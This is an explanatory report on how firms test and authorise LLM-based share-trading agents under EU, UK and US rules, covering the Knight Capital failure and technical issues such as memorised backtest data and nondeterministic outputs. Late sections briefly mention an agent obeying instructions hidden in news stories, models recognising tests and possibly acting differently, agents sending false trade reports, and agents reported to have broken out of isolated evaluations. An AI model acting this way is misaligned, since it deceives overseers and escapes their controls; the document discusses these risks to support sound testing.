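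An agent launched just after one review could trade for almost a year before the next. The annual report is therefore a poor substitute for careful testing and authorisation before launch.

As part of the same review, Article 10 requires the firm to run stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. The firm must also test whether such conditions would overwhelm its controls, including its pre-trade controls, its surveillance for market manipulation and its kill function (the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders at once).

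To take an invented example, if the firm's busiest day in the past six months had 60,000 messages and €300 million of trading, it would test at 120,000 messages and €600 million. RTS 6 does not specify whether to measure the peak by the day or by the second, whereas RTS 7 requires venues to measure theirs by the second. Spread evenly over an 8.5-hour day, 120,000 messages come to about four a second, but the firm's busiest day might have included 500 in one second. A firm that wants a demanding test should therefore double its busiest second as well as its busiest day.

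ESMA considers the message test relatively straightforward. Testing trading volume is harder because it involves the whole cycle from generating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA therefore asks only for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope. For the example agent, that cycle begins with the hosted model, so the firm would have to find out whether the model's supplier could handle twice the usual number of requests.

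These tests measure capacity. The example agent sends at most 200 orders a day and would add little to the load, so the firm could pass easily without learning how the agent reacts to a market panic. The firm should already have tested that reaction before launch, under Article 5.

### How firms comply in practice

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025). The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and chose firms of different sizes with varying approaches to algorithmic trading. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and could support its conclusions. It then requested data and held meetings to examine particular areas more closely.

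The FCA found that self-assessments and governance had improved since its previous review in 2018. Most firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, and many of these inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour, which a tester needs to know to judge whether something has gone wrong. Most firms also had formal launch procedures. At some, compliance staff questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market.

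Firms launched algorithms cautiously, introducing them in phases and closely scrutinising small pilot trades. When moving an algorithm to a new market, many firms reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, even if it had been used successfully for years.

Testing was less consistent. Some firms simulated theoretical scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and others did both. The better firms chose stressful periods and updated their data quickly after new market shocks. But some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and some firms tested without a formal written policy. Some also focused on whether an algorithm worked technically and relied mostly on post-trade surveillance to catch conduct risks such as market manipulation.

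Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation testing, and some had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed the algorithms. A firm that builds an agent on a hosted model would be in a similar position.

The FCA also found that some inventories did not specify who could operate an algorithm. At some firms, it was unclear who owned important parts of the launch process or was responsible for particular trading controls. Compliance staff did not always have the technical knowledge to challenge the traders. Some self-assessments omitted a few subjects, including IT outsourcing and compliance training.

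Surveillance for market abuse had similar problems. Many firms had adapted their systems to the kind of trading they did, and most had clear procedures for escalating alerts. Others had not invested enough to keep up with their growth, or had no formal process for investigating alerts. Some had only a few employees to handle a very large number of alerts.

The review covered only ten firms, and the FCA reports most findings as "some" or "many" without giving numbers. The review also began with documents the firms had written about themselves. The findings are better evidence of which weaknesses occur than of how common they are.

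The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that it also used attestations with two of them. An attestation is a firm's formal statement to the regulator that it has taken, or will take, a particular action. The FCA also said it had made no further data requests since completing the review, but it replied in September, only weeks after publishing the findings, so this does not show that it had lost interest.

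In 2024, national regulators in the EU reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in coordination with ESMA. The review, known as a common supervisory action, followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. According to ESMA, the aims were to learn how firms complied with the rules on these controls, to assess whether the controls were adequate in different countries, and to find out where firms and supervisors needed more guidance. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their implementation and governance often differed and were not always robust.

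The 2024 exercise did not cover all of launch testing, so it provides little evidence on how well EU firms carry out the other steps. Its findings on pre-trade controls resemble the FCA's. All ten UK firms had adequate pre-trade controls, though some could not say clearly who was responsible for them. These findings suggest a typical firm is better prepared to stop an oversized order from a new agent than to show that it tested the agent properly. The FCA welcomed firms' strong controls but stressed that they still had to test their algorithms appropriately before deployment.

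### Differences in the UK

UK firms follow the same steps under the UK's version of RTS 6. They also have to follow the FCA's Handbook of rules and guidance, in which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys names chapter MAR 7A as the most relevant. Firms should be careful about relying on the copy of the European Commission regulation on the UK government's legislation website, which carries a warning that British regulators may have amended the regulation because of Brexit and that the website does not show those amendments.

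Banks and the largest investment firms also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The expectations in its supervisory statement SS5/18 (PRA, 2018) are more specific than RTS 6 about who must be involved in a launch. Every algorithm needs an owner accountable for its use and performance. Before approval, each relevant function, including the trading desk and risk management, has to sign off on the risks that concern it, under both normal and severe but plausible conditions. The firm must also identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and include that responsibility in the manager's formal statement of responsibilities.

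The PRA expects a competent team that was not involved in developing the code to do the testing, whereas Articles 5 to 7 of RTS 6 do not require independent testers. The example agent's standing instructions shape its trading as code would, so a bank should also keep the person who wrote them off the testing team, even if that person wrote no code.

The test documents must record any material differences between the test and live environments. The PRA also wants firms to treat each variation of an algorithm, such as a version for another region, as a new algorithm that needs its own testing and approval. A bank that gave the example agent different instructions for British and German shares would probably have to test and approve each version separately.

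SS5/18 applies to all of a firm's algorithmic trading, including spot currency contracts. A currency-quoting bot that falls outside the EU's legal definition of algorithmic trading could therefore still need testing and approval at a British bank.

The FCA has been moving rules inherited from the EU into its Handbook. In October 2025, it published final rules to replace the UK version of the MiFID II regulation on firms' organisation (Simmons & Simmons, *The MiFID Org Reg*, 2025). Article 9 of RTS 6 refers to that regulation to identify the risk management function that writes the validation report, so UK firms now have to find the corresponding requirements in the Handbook.

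RTS 7 is likely to follow. In July 2026, the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposed moving it to a new Handbook chapter, MAR 16. The draft keeps the certificate almost word for word, and the FCA says the redrafting does not change policy. The existing text requires testing before deployment but is less explicit about when the certificate is due. Under the draft, the venue must require both the certificate and the explanation of the testing before deployment.

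The draft section on the certificate omits the assurance in Recital 13 that venues need not validate members' tests. Some venues may therefore ask more questions than they do now, unless the FCA provides the same assurance elsewhere. The consultation closed on 16 October 2026, and the FCA aims to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027. The consultation would not move RTS 6, so a UK firm's own testing duties would stay the same.

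## Clearing an algorithm for launch in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the testing certificate that EU and UK trading venues collect from their members. For shares and other securities, the main requirement is the Market Access Rule. Algorithm testing falls mostly under FINRA's rules for its member firms. The example firm's American affiliate has to comply with both.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

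The SEC wrote the rule partly to end "naked" access, in which customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's identifier without the broker checking them first. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) calculated that a malfunctioning algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second could send 120,000 orders if staff took two minutes to notice. At 300 shares an order and $20 a share, those orders would be worth $720 million.

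The broker-dealer must therefore have automatic controls that act before an order enters the market. This applies whether it trades for itself or a customer, on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a privately run venue).

To limit its financial risk, the broker-dealer sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for the whole firm. Its systems must block orders that would exceed either one. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is abnormal, too many arrive in a short time, or they duplicate earlier orders.

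Suppose the broker-dealer limits the EU firm to $5 million of orders a day and blocks any single order above $100,000. If the example agent adds a zero to an order for 1,000 shares at $50, the size check blocks the resulting $500,000 order. If the agent misreads a profit warning as good news and buys 1,000 shares at $50, the order goes through because $50,000 is below the single-order limit.

Other controls enforce trading law. The broker-dealer must block any order that has not met every legal requirement that applies before entry. For a short sale, in which the seller does not own the shares, the broker-dealer must mark the order as short and either borrow the shares or have reasonable grounds to believe it can. The controls must also block orders for securities that the firm or its customer may not trade, restrict trading systems to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate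 reports of completed trades.

The restriction to authorised people needs interpretation for an agent, which is not a person and has whatever access the firm gives it. The broker-dealer could keep a list of the people who may start the agent or change its instructions. It could also require that only the firm's own code, and never the hosted model, has the passwords to the order system.

### Direct and exclusive control

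The broker-dealer must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may allocate some of them to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker-dealer and can apply them more effectively. The EU firm in the example is not registered in the US, so its American affiliate needs its own controls on the agent's orders, even though RTS 6 already requires the EU firm to have some.

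The broker-dealer also cannot count the model supplier's safeguards as controls under the rule. A hosted model may usefully refuse to place an order that looks manipulative, but the supplier decides when it refuses and can change that without asking the broker-dealer. A sentence in the standing instructions, such as "never order more than $100,000", is not a control under the rule either, because it makes a large order less likely but cannot block one.

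FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings, shows that some firms did not properly oversee much simpler tools. They relied on vendors' controls without understanding how these worked, or let a trading system set the thresholds for their bond orders. Some did not know what their thresholds were. Examiners also criticised firms that could not justify their thresholds or had poor procedures for changing them during the day. Temporarily raising a threshold is risky if nobody lowers it again, and FINRA asks whether firms use automated controls to restore the original level.

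### What the chief executive certifies

At least once a year, the broker-dealer must review its market access business and the effectiveness of its controls, following written procedures and documenting the result. The chief executive must certify that this review took place and that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

The certificate covers the controls and not the algorithm, so a firm that certified its controls in January could launch an agent in March without a new certificate. It would still have to keep its controls adequate for the new business.

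FINRA calls it an effective practice to test the controls periodically as a basis for the certificate. To test the size check for the example agent, staff could submit the $500,000 order themselves in a test system and see whether the check stops it. They would not need the language model, and the result would still hold if the supplier replaced the model.

A broker-dealer's chief executive must make a second annual certification under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, stating that the firm has "processes" to establish, review and test its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a short guide for small firms, treats the two certifications as separate but lets a firm combine them in one document that includes the substance of both.

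In October 2026, FINRA was preparing to ask the SEC to approve a different annual deadline for "CEO certification". The term presumably refers to the Rule 3130 certificate, since FINRA cannot amend the SEC's own rule.

### Knight Capital

The SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight Capital, a broker-dealer that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order, traces the failure to an update of Knight's order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to trading venues.

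Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Its new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had traded. Nobody retested Power Peg after that change or noticed that it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

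In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

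Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million a minute during the malfunction. Other investors were also affected, because Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the malfunction, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

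Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router. It had no adequate control at the router's output, such as comparing the orders coming out with those going in. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits.

The chief executive's certificate was also defective. In March 2012, he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, but the rule required him to certify that Knight's controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. The word "processes" may have come from Rule 3130, where it would have been correct. Eight senior employees signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was in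 compliance.

Better wording would not have prevented the loss. In its initial assessment, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its staff also reacted narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

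According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

The SEC also found that Knight had breached the rule's general duty to manage risk because it lacked adequate procedures for deploying code and responding to incidents. On this reading, a chief executive who certifies compliance also certifies that the firm has adequate procedures for launching software, but not that any particular algorithm is sound. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on that reading in its case.

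The example agent makes only 200 decisions a day, so its decisions alone could not cause a flood of orders like Knight's, but the ordinary code around it could. Suppose the order tool failed to register confirmations and sent the same €50,000 order again every second for 45 minutes. It would send 2,700 orders worth €135 million, more than 13 times the agent's usual daily total. A check for duplicates at the last step before the exchange would stop the repeats, whatever caused them.

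### FINRA's supervision rule and testing guidance

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each member to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, issued in 2015 as Regulatory Notice 15-09, applies this duty to algorithmic trading. It states that firms must have appropriate policies and procedures to review and test any trading algorithm they use, from development through monitoring after launch.

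The notice leaves the details to the firm. The effective practices it lists are suggestions, drawn largely from FINRA's examinations and investigations, and a firm that adopted all of them could still breach its duties. Many of these practices will be familiar to a firm that has followed RTS 6. FINRA suggests testing in a separate environment, starting with a small pilot, watching the algorithm in real time after launch, and being able to disable it quickly. It also suggests having people other than the developers run the tests, and setting up a risk committee that includes staff from outside trading.

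An American firm therefore has more freedom than an EU firm to decide how to test an agent, but less certainty about how much testing is enough. It may not find out whether it tested enough until an examiner asks or something goes wrong.

Most of these practices work for the example agent, but two are harder to apply. FINRA suggests a basic summary of each algorithm, so that supervisors can understand its intended function without reading code. The agent's standing instructions are already in plain English and could almost serve as that summary. But they describe what the firm wants the agent to do, and a supervisor could easily mistake them for a description of what it does. With a conventional program, someone can at least check the code to find out.

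FINRA also suggests archiving old versions of the code so that the firm can retrieve them. The firm can archive its own code and instructions but not the hosted model. If the supplier withdraws that model, the firm can no longer rerun the version that placed a disputed order and would have to rely on its logs. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

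### Who registers as the agent's designer

FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires some of the people who design, significantly modify or supervise trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an examination. FINRA announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21, after the SEC approved it. The requirement covers strategies in shares and in preferred or convertible debt securities, so a designer whose agent trades only government bonds would not need to register under this provision.

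The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) explains who has to register. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer turns it into software, both must register. A junior programmer on the developer's team normally does not have to. The aim is for the firm to have at least one person who knows both the strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the product is designed to comply with the rules.

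The order also covers algorithms from outside suppliers. If a supplier builds an algorithm to a firm's specification, the employee who directs the supplier must register. If the firm buys a finished algorithm and does not significantly modify it, nobody at the firm has to register as its designer, but the person who monitors its performance must still register. In every case, the firm is responsible for what the algorithm does.

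A firm that builds an agent on a hosted model would have a weak argument that it bought a finished product, because the supplier sells a general-purpose model that does not generate orders by itself. The model becomes a trading strategy only when someone at the firm gives it an aim, a list of shares and an order tool. That person is the designer in any ordinary sense, even if they wrote only English sentences. A lead developer who built the tools and the surrounding code would probably have to register too.

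The rule applies only to people associated with a FINRA member. The example agent's designers work for the EU firm, so they must register only if they also count as associated with the firm's American affiliate. If they do not, the affiliate still needs a registered person to supervise its own trading.

The rule is harder to apply to changes to the agent. According to the order, a significant modification is generally any change to an algorithm's code that affects the logic and functioning of its strategy. Changing the agent's standing instructions from "sell after a forecast cut" to "consider selling after a forecast cut" alters its strategy without altering any code. The purpose of the rule suggests that a registered person should be responsible for that edit. FINRA has left room for this reading by noting that the meaning of "algorithmic trading strategy" may evolve as firms develop new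 strategies.

FINRA's examples also assume a conventional program. Changing data suppliers is generally not a significant modification, while changing a strategy's benchmark generally is. A program that takes in share prices would get much the same data from any accurate feed. But switching news services could change the example agent's trading considerably, because the agent would be reading different articles.

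The model's supplier can update it without anyone at the firm changing anything. The supplier's engineers are not associated with a FINRA member, so they do not have to register, and they may not know that anyone is using the model to trade. If the firm can choose whether to accept the new version, the employee who makes that decision is the nearest equivalent to a responsible designer. A sensible firm would name one registered person who must approve changes to the instructions, tools, data sources and model version. That person could judge the model itself only from test results, because the firm has no access to its training.

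### Futures and the CFTC's choice

The example agent trades only shares. If it traded futures on US exchanges, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would be the regulator, and the firm would have far fewer testing duties under federal rules.

The CFTC once planned something closer to the EU's approach. In September 2013, it approved a paper seeking comments on possible risk controls for automated trading (mentioned in FINRA Notice 15-09). In November 2015, it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required certain algorithmic traders to register, test their algorithms, apply pre-trade controls and keep their source code available for inspection.

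The source code provision drew the strongest opposition. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and the original proposal would have let the CFTC inspect it without a subpoena. In November 2016, the CFTC published a revised version that restricted this access and reduced the number of firms affected. Firms that used outside software and could not meet some of the requirements themselves could comply by obtaining a certification from the supplier and checking it themselves. A firm using a hosted model would have needed a similar arrangement, though a supplier of general-purpose models might well have refused to certify that its model met rules for trading software.

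The CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted the Electronic Trading Risk Principles that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce market disruptions from electronic trading, to subject all electronic orders to their own pre-trade controls, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. They do not require traders to test their algorithms or anyone at a trading firm to sign off on them, although an exchange can impose such duties on its participants. Separate CFTC rules require the brokers that clear futures trades to set risk limits for their customers.

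Supporters of the principles argued that exchanges could update their controls as technology changed, whereas detailed rules would soon be out of date. Critics replied that the principles mostly endorsed what exchanges were already doing. LLM agents give some support to both sides. An exchange's limit on order size works as well on an agent as on any other algorithm, and a 2015 rule about source code would have missed most of what determines an agent's behaviour. But an exchange sees only the orders, so under the principles nobody outside the firm has to ask whether it tested the agent.

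### What FINRA has said about agents

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), it was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. It also warned that general-purpose agents might lack the knowledge for specialised work, and that a long chain of reasoning could make an outcome hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to monitor an agent's access to systems, record its actions and restrict them.

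A blog post on agents followed on 27 January 2026, as reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). In the post, Ruppert acknowledged that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. The post created no new requirements, and FINRA repeated that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

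FINRA's latest advice, in its report for 2027 published on 7 December 2026, is stricter. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the safeguards FINRA suggests for agents, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

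Taken literally, the advice on access would rule out the example agent. But it is a suggested practice, and the agent types listed in Ruppert's post include ones that trade. The broker-dealer could argue that the agent has no direct access, because the model only outputs text and the firm's code determines whether an order is sent. An examiner might disagree, since the agent would still be choosing the trades. A firm that goes ahead should at least record why it departed from the advice and which controls it relies on instead.

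FINRA may issue more formal guidance. It held a roundtable on AI in September 2026, and its October agenda includes draft guidance on using AI tools under its rules, scheduled for "Q4 2026 and following".

The SEC and the CFTC do not appear to have adopted any rule specifically for LLM trading agents. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that SEC examiners will scrutinise "super intelligence threats", among other subjects, over the next year. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of AI agents on retail trading platforms, including what brokers and AI developers should be responsible for.

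### The EU, the UK and the US compared

The table compares the rules for an agent that trades shares.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm tests | The algorithm, away from live trading; its connection to the venue; systems and controls under stress every year | As in the EU; the PRA also expects banks to use testers who did not develop the code | The effectiveness of the market access controls, reviewed at least once a year; the algorithm too, under FINRA's supervision rule, but by methods the firm chooses |
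| Who signs | A person designated by senior management authorises the launch; the venue's member certifies the testing; senior management approves the annual validation report | As in the EU; at banks, each relevant function also signs off on its risks, and a named senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading | The chief executive certifies the controls and procedures every year; no outside body collects a signature for each algorithm |
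| What the regulator sees without asking | A notification that the firm trades by algorithm | The same notification; for banks, also the senior manager's statement of responsibilities | The registrations of the algorithm's main designers and their supervisors; no routine notice of a new algorithm |
| What the regulator can ask for | Details of strategies, tests and controls, and the annual self-assessment | The same | The written description of the controls, supervisory procedures, records of reviews and tests, and the chief executive's certificate |

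## Testing an agent before launch

To test whether the example agent meets the RTS 6 requirement that it "does not behave in an unintended manner", the firm needs a written list of the errors that would count. Suppose it lists four serious ones: trading a share outside the permitted 40, selling more than a quarter of a holding on a single report, sending an order that contradicts the agent's own conclusion, and obeying an instruction hidden in a news story. The list leaves out losing money because RTS 6 does not require an algorithm to be profitable, and a sensible order can still lose money. Most published tests of LLM trading agents measure returns, so they are useful to the firm mainly for showing how past data can mislead a tester and how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

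### Events the model has already read about

A backtest runs a strategy on past market data to find out what it would have done. Backtests are less reliable for LLM agents because the model may have read about the test period in training, a problem researchers call look-ahead contamination. A model whose training data end in 2025 has probably read many accounts of the March 2020 crash and the recovery that followed. It might therefore hold its shares in a replay of that crash but sell them in a new one.

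Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was still right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010, about as often as for earlier ones, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cut-off in October 2023. The 40% figure rests on few quarters, but the gap is very large. Removing identifying details did not work reliably either. After the researchers took names, numbers, places and dates out of transcripts of earnings calls, the model still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call.

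Contamination can make an agent look much better than it is. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agents, all using GPT-4o, in two periods with similar market gains, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, which came after the model's training cut-off. The periods may have differed in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

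A good backtest can also come from a lucky choice of shares and dates. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined FinMem, a published agent, using a testing framework they built called FINSABER. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio (return above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility) was 2.68 for six months of trading Tesla shares. Reruns over the same months gave 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another. Across randomly selected shares between 2004 and 2024, FinMem averaged −0.25, while buying and holding the shares averaged 0.32. Most of those years fell before the models' training cut-offs, so training on data about a period does not guarantee good results in it.

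A firm can avoid testing a model on events it remembers by using data from after its training cut-off. It can also check what the model remembers. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For movements after the cut-off, the correlation was 0.25, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from zero. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a different model's recall fell to about zero in the year after its cut-off. But the period after the cut-off is short for any recent model, and it may not include a crash.

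Recent data can still give an agent information from the future if the firm handles them carelessly. US share trading normally closes at 16:00, but a database may file a 16:05 headline under the same date. A backtest that trades at that day's closing price then lets the agent act on news that had not yet been published. Wang tested this with a simple rule that bought a company's shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when Wang matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% a trade when Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next day's opening price.

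Wang's benchmark includes a test for such leaks. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether the agent's inputs up to that day have changed. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided the agent made decisions on the chosen days.

### Why the same input can produce different orders

A setting called temperature controls the random draw that makes the example agent's orders vary. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely candidate, so the same input should always produce the same text.

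Small rounding differences on the supplier's machines often cause an LLM to give different outputs for the same input. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on which other customers' requests the servers are processing. If this changes one word the model chooses, the rest of the text can change too, because the model builds on that word. Some models also send each piece of text through only a few of their many internal sub-networks, and rounding differences can change which ones.

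*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models acted on a simple trading task. Each model chose once a day whether to buy, hold or sell bitcoin, using price data from 2025, and went through the year five times. At a temperature of zero, any two runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed on only 36% to 48% of their actions. One run lost nearly half its money, while others roughly broke even. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash was more consistent, and its runs agreed on about 85% of their actions.

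A firm that runs the model on its own computers can remove most of this variation. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) describes agents that ran at a temperature of zero on software that keeps other requests from affecting the result. It reports that identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. At that rate, if the example agent made six calls for each decision, or 1,200 a day, only two or three replies a day would differ. But the example agent uses a hosted model, and its firm cannot normally control how the supplier's servers do their arithmetic.

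A repeatable agent can still be inaccurate. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models almost always repeated themselves but were only 20% to 42% accurate. The most advanced models repeated themselves between 50% and 96% of the time. A fixed setting also doesn't help with small differences between inputs. An agent that always gives the same answer to one set of headlines may give a different answer if the headlines arrive in another order.

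An agent can place different orders in the same situation without any of them being wrong. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, presented models with 280 recorded trading situations, three times each, and required a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable cost, but this is only weak reassurance because the models' choices were about as good as random ones. The firm should therefore define a range of acceptable orders for each test situation and count how often the agent goes outside it.

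Finding a rare fault takes many runs of the same situation. A fault that appears in one run in 50 has a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. The firm needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The firm could avoid the problem by having the model write a conventional trading program that places the orders. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing models, and found that the programs performed almost equally well at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The firm can test such a program by ordinary means. However, a fixed program cannot interpret an unexpected news story, and the ability to do so is a large part of the reason for using an LLM agent.

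### Testing text that nobody can list

To choose news stories for testing, the firm can start by listing the features that might matter, such as the type of event, the source, the tone and whether another report contradicts the story. Ten features with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen stories can include every pair of values from different features. Testing pairs works well in ordinary software, where many faults depend on only one or two conditions. A language model, however, may also react to wording that no list of features captures.

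The firm can learn more by changing one fact at a time. If a tester turns the lift manufacturer's forecast cut into a forecast increase, the agent should stop selling. If the tester changes only the journalist's name, the agent's orders should stay within their usual range. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues tested five agents by altering or removing events, prices and other data for ten large companies. The agents left 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged. Some alterations may not have justified a new prediction, but the high figures suggest the agents relied partly on what the model had memorised.

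In these tests, the firm should compare the agent's orders rather than its returns. Wang gave some agents headlines about the wrong companies and found no measurable change in their returns, even though good news clearly made agents more likely to buy a share. A test based on returns could therefore miss an agent that was trading on another company's news.

The agent's other inputs need the same treatment. Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had already deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. In one of their experiments, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. Layout also affected which assets agents chose. When agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets, they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. For the example agent,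 the tester should plant outdated notes, return empty or failed tool results, and use exactly the same layout as in live trading. The tester should also run a separate test with portfolio data missing. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for options trading, removing information about the agents' current holdings roughly tripled their average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak).

### When a model recognises a test, and when a test reaches live systems

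Test results mean little if the agent behaves differently in tests than in live trading. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that some of their models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. A trading test contains many such clues, including dummy share symbols, round prices and past dates. Masking the data may not be enough, since GPT-4o could identify companies from masked transcripts. It is uncertain how much recognising a test changes a trading agent's behaviour. The firm can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about testing, though their absence proves little. It can also compare the agent's orders in tests with its orders in similar situations on live data, and distrust the test results if the orders differ.

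The separate test environment that RTS 6 requires has to cover the agent's other tools as well as its orders and portfolio data. During a replay of last August, a live news search would return articles from September, giving the agent information it could not have had at the time. The agent could also send colleagues a false report of a trade through the internal messaging tool. If testing and live trading share one account with the model's supplier, thousands of test runs could use up the request allowance that live agents need.

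The firm should give its test system separate accounts and passwords and leave no network route to the live order system, because telling an agent to stay inside the test does not isolate it. In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken out of a supposedly isolated evaluation.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the firm has dealt with these problems and sees no serious error in *n* independent runs. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this bound to the example agent, which makes 200 decisions a day over the 252 trading days of a typical US year.

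| Clean, independent runs | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day | Serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06 | 15 |
| 50,400 | 0.006% | 0.012 | 3 |
| 151,200 | 0.002% | 0.004 | 1 |

A thousand clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 0.6 serious errors a day, though the true rate may be far lower. To bring the upper bound down to one error a year, the firm needs about 151,000 clean runs, or three years' worth of decisions. A single error among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 a year.

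The runs may be affordable. At a hypothetical price of €0.20 each, 151,000 runs would cost about €30,000. Grading them is harder, because code can check whether an order names a permitted share but not whether the agent misread a news story. A person who spent one minute on each run would need about 2,500 hours.

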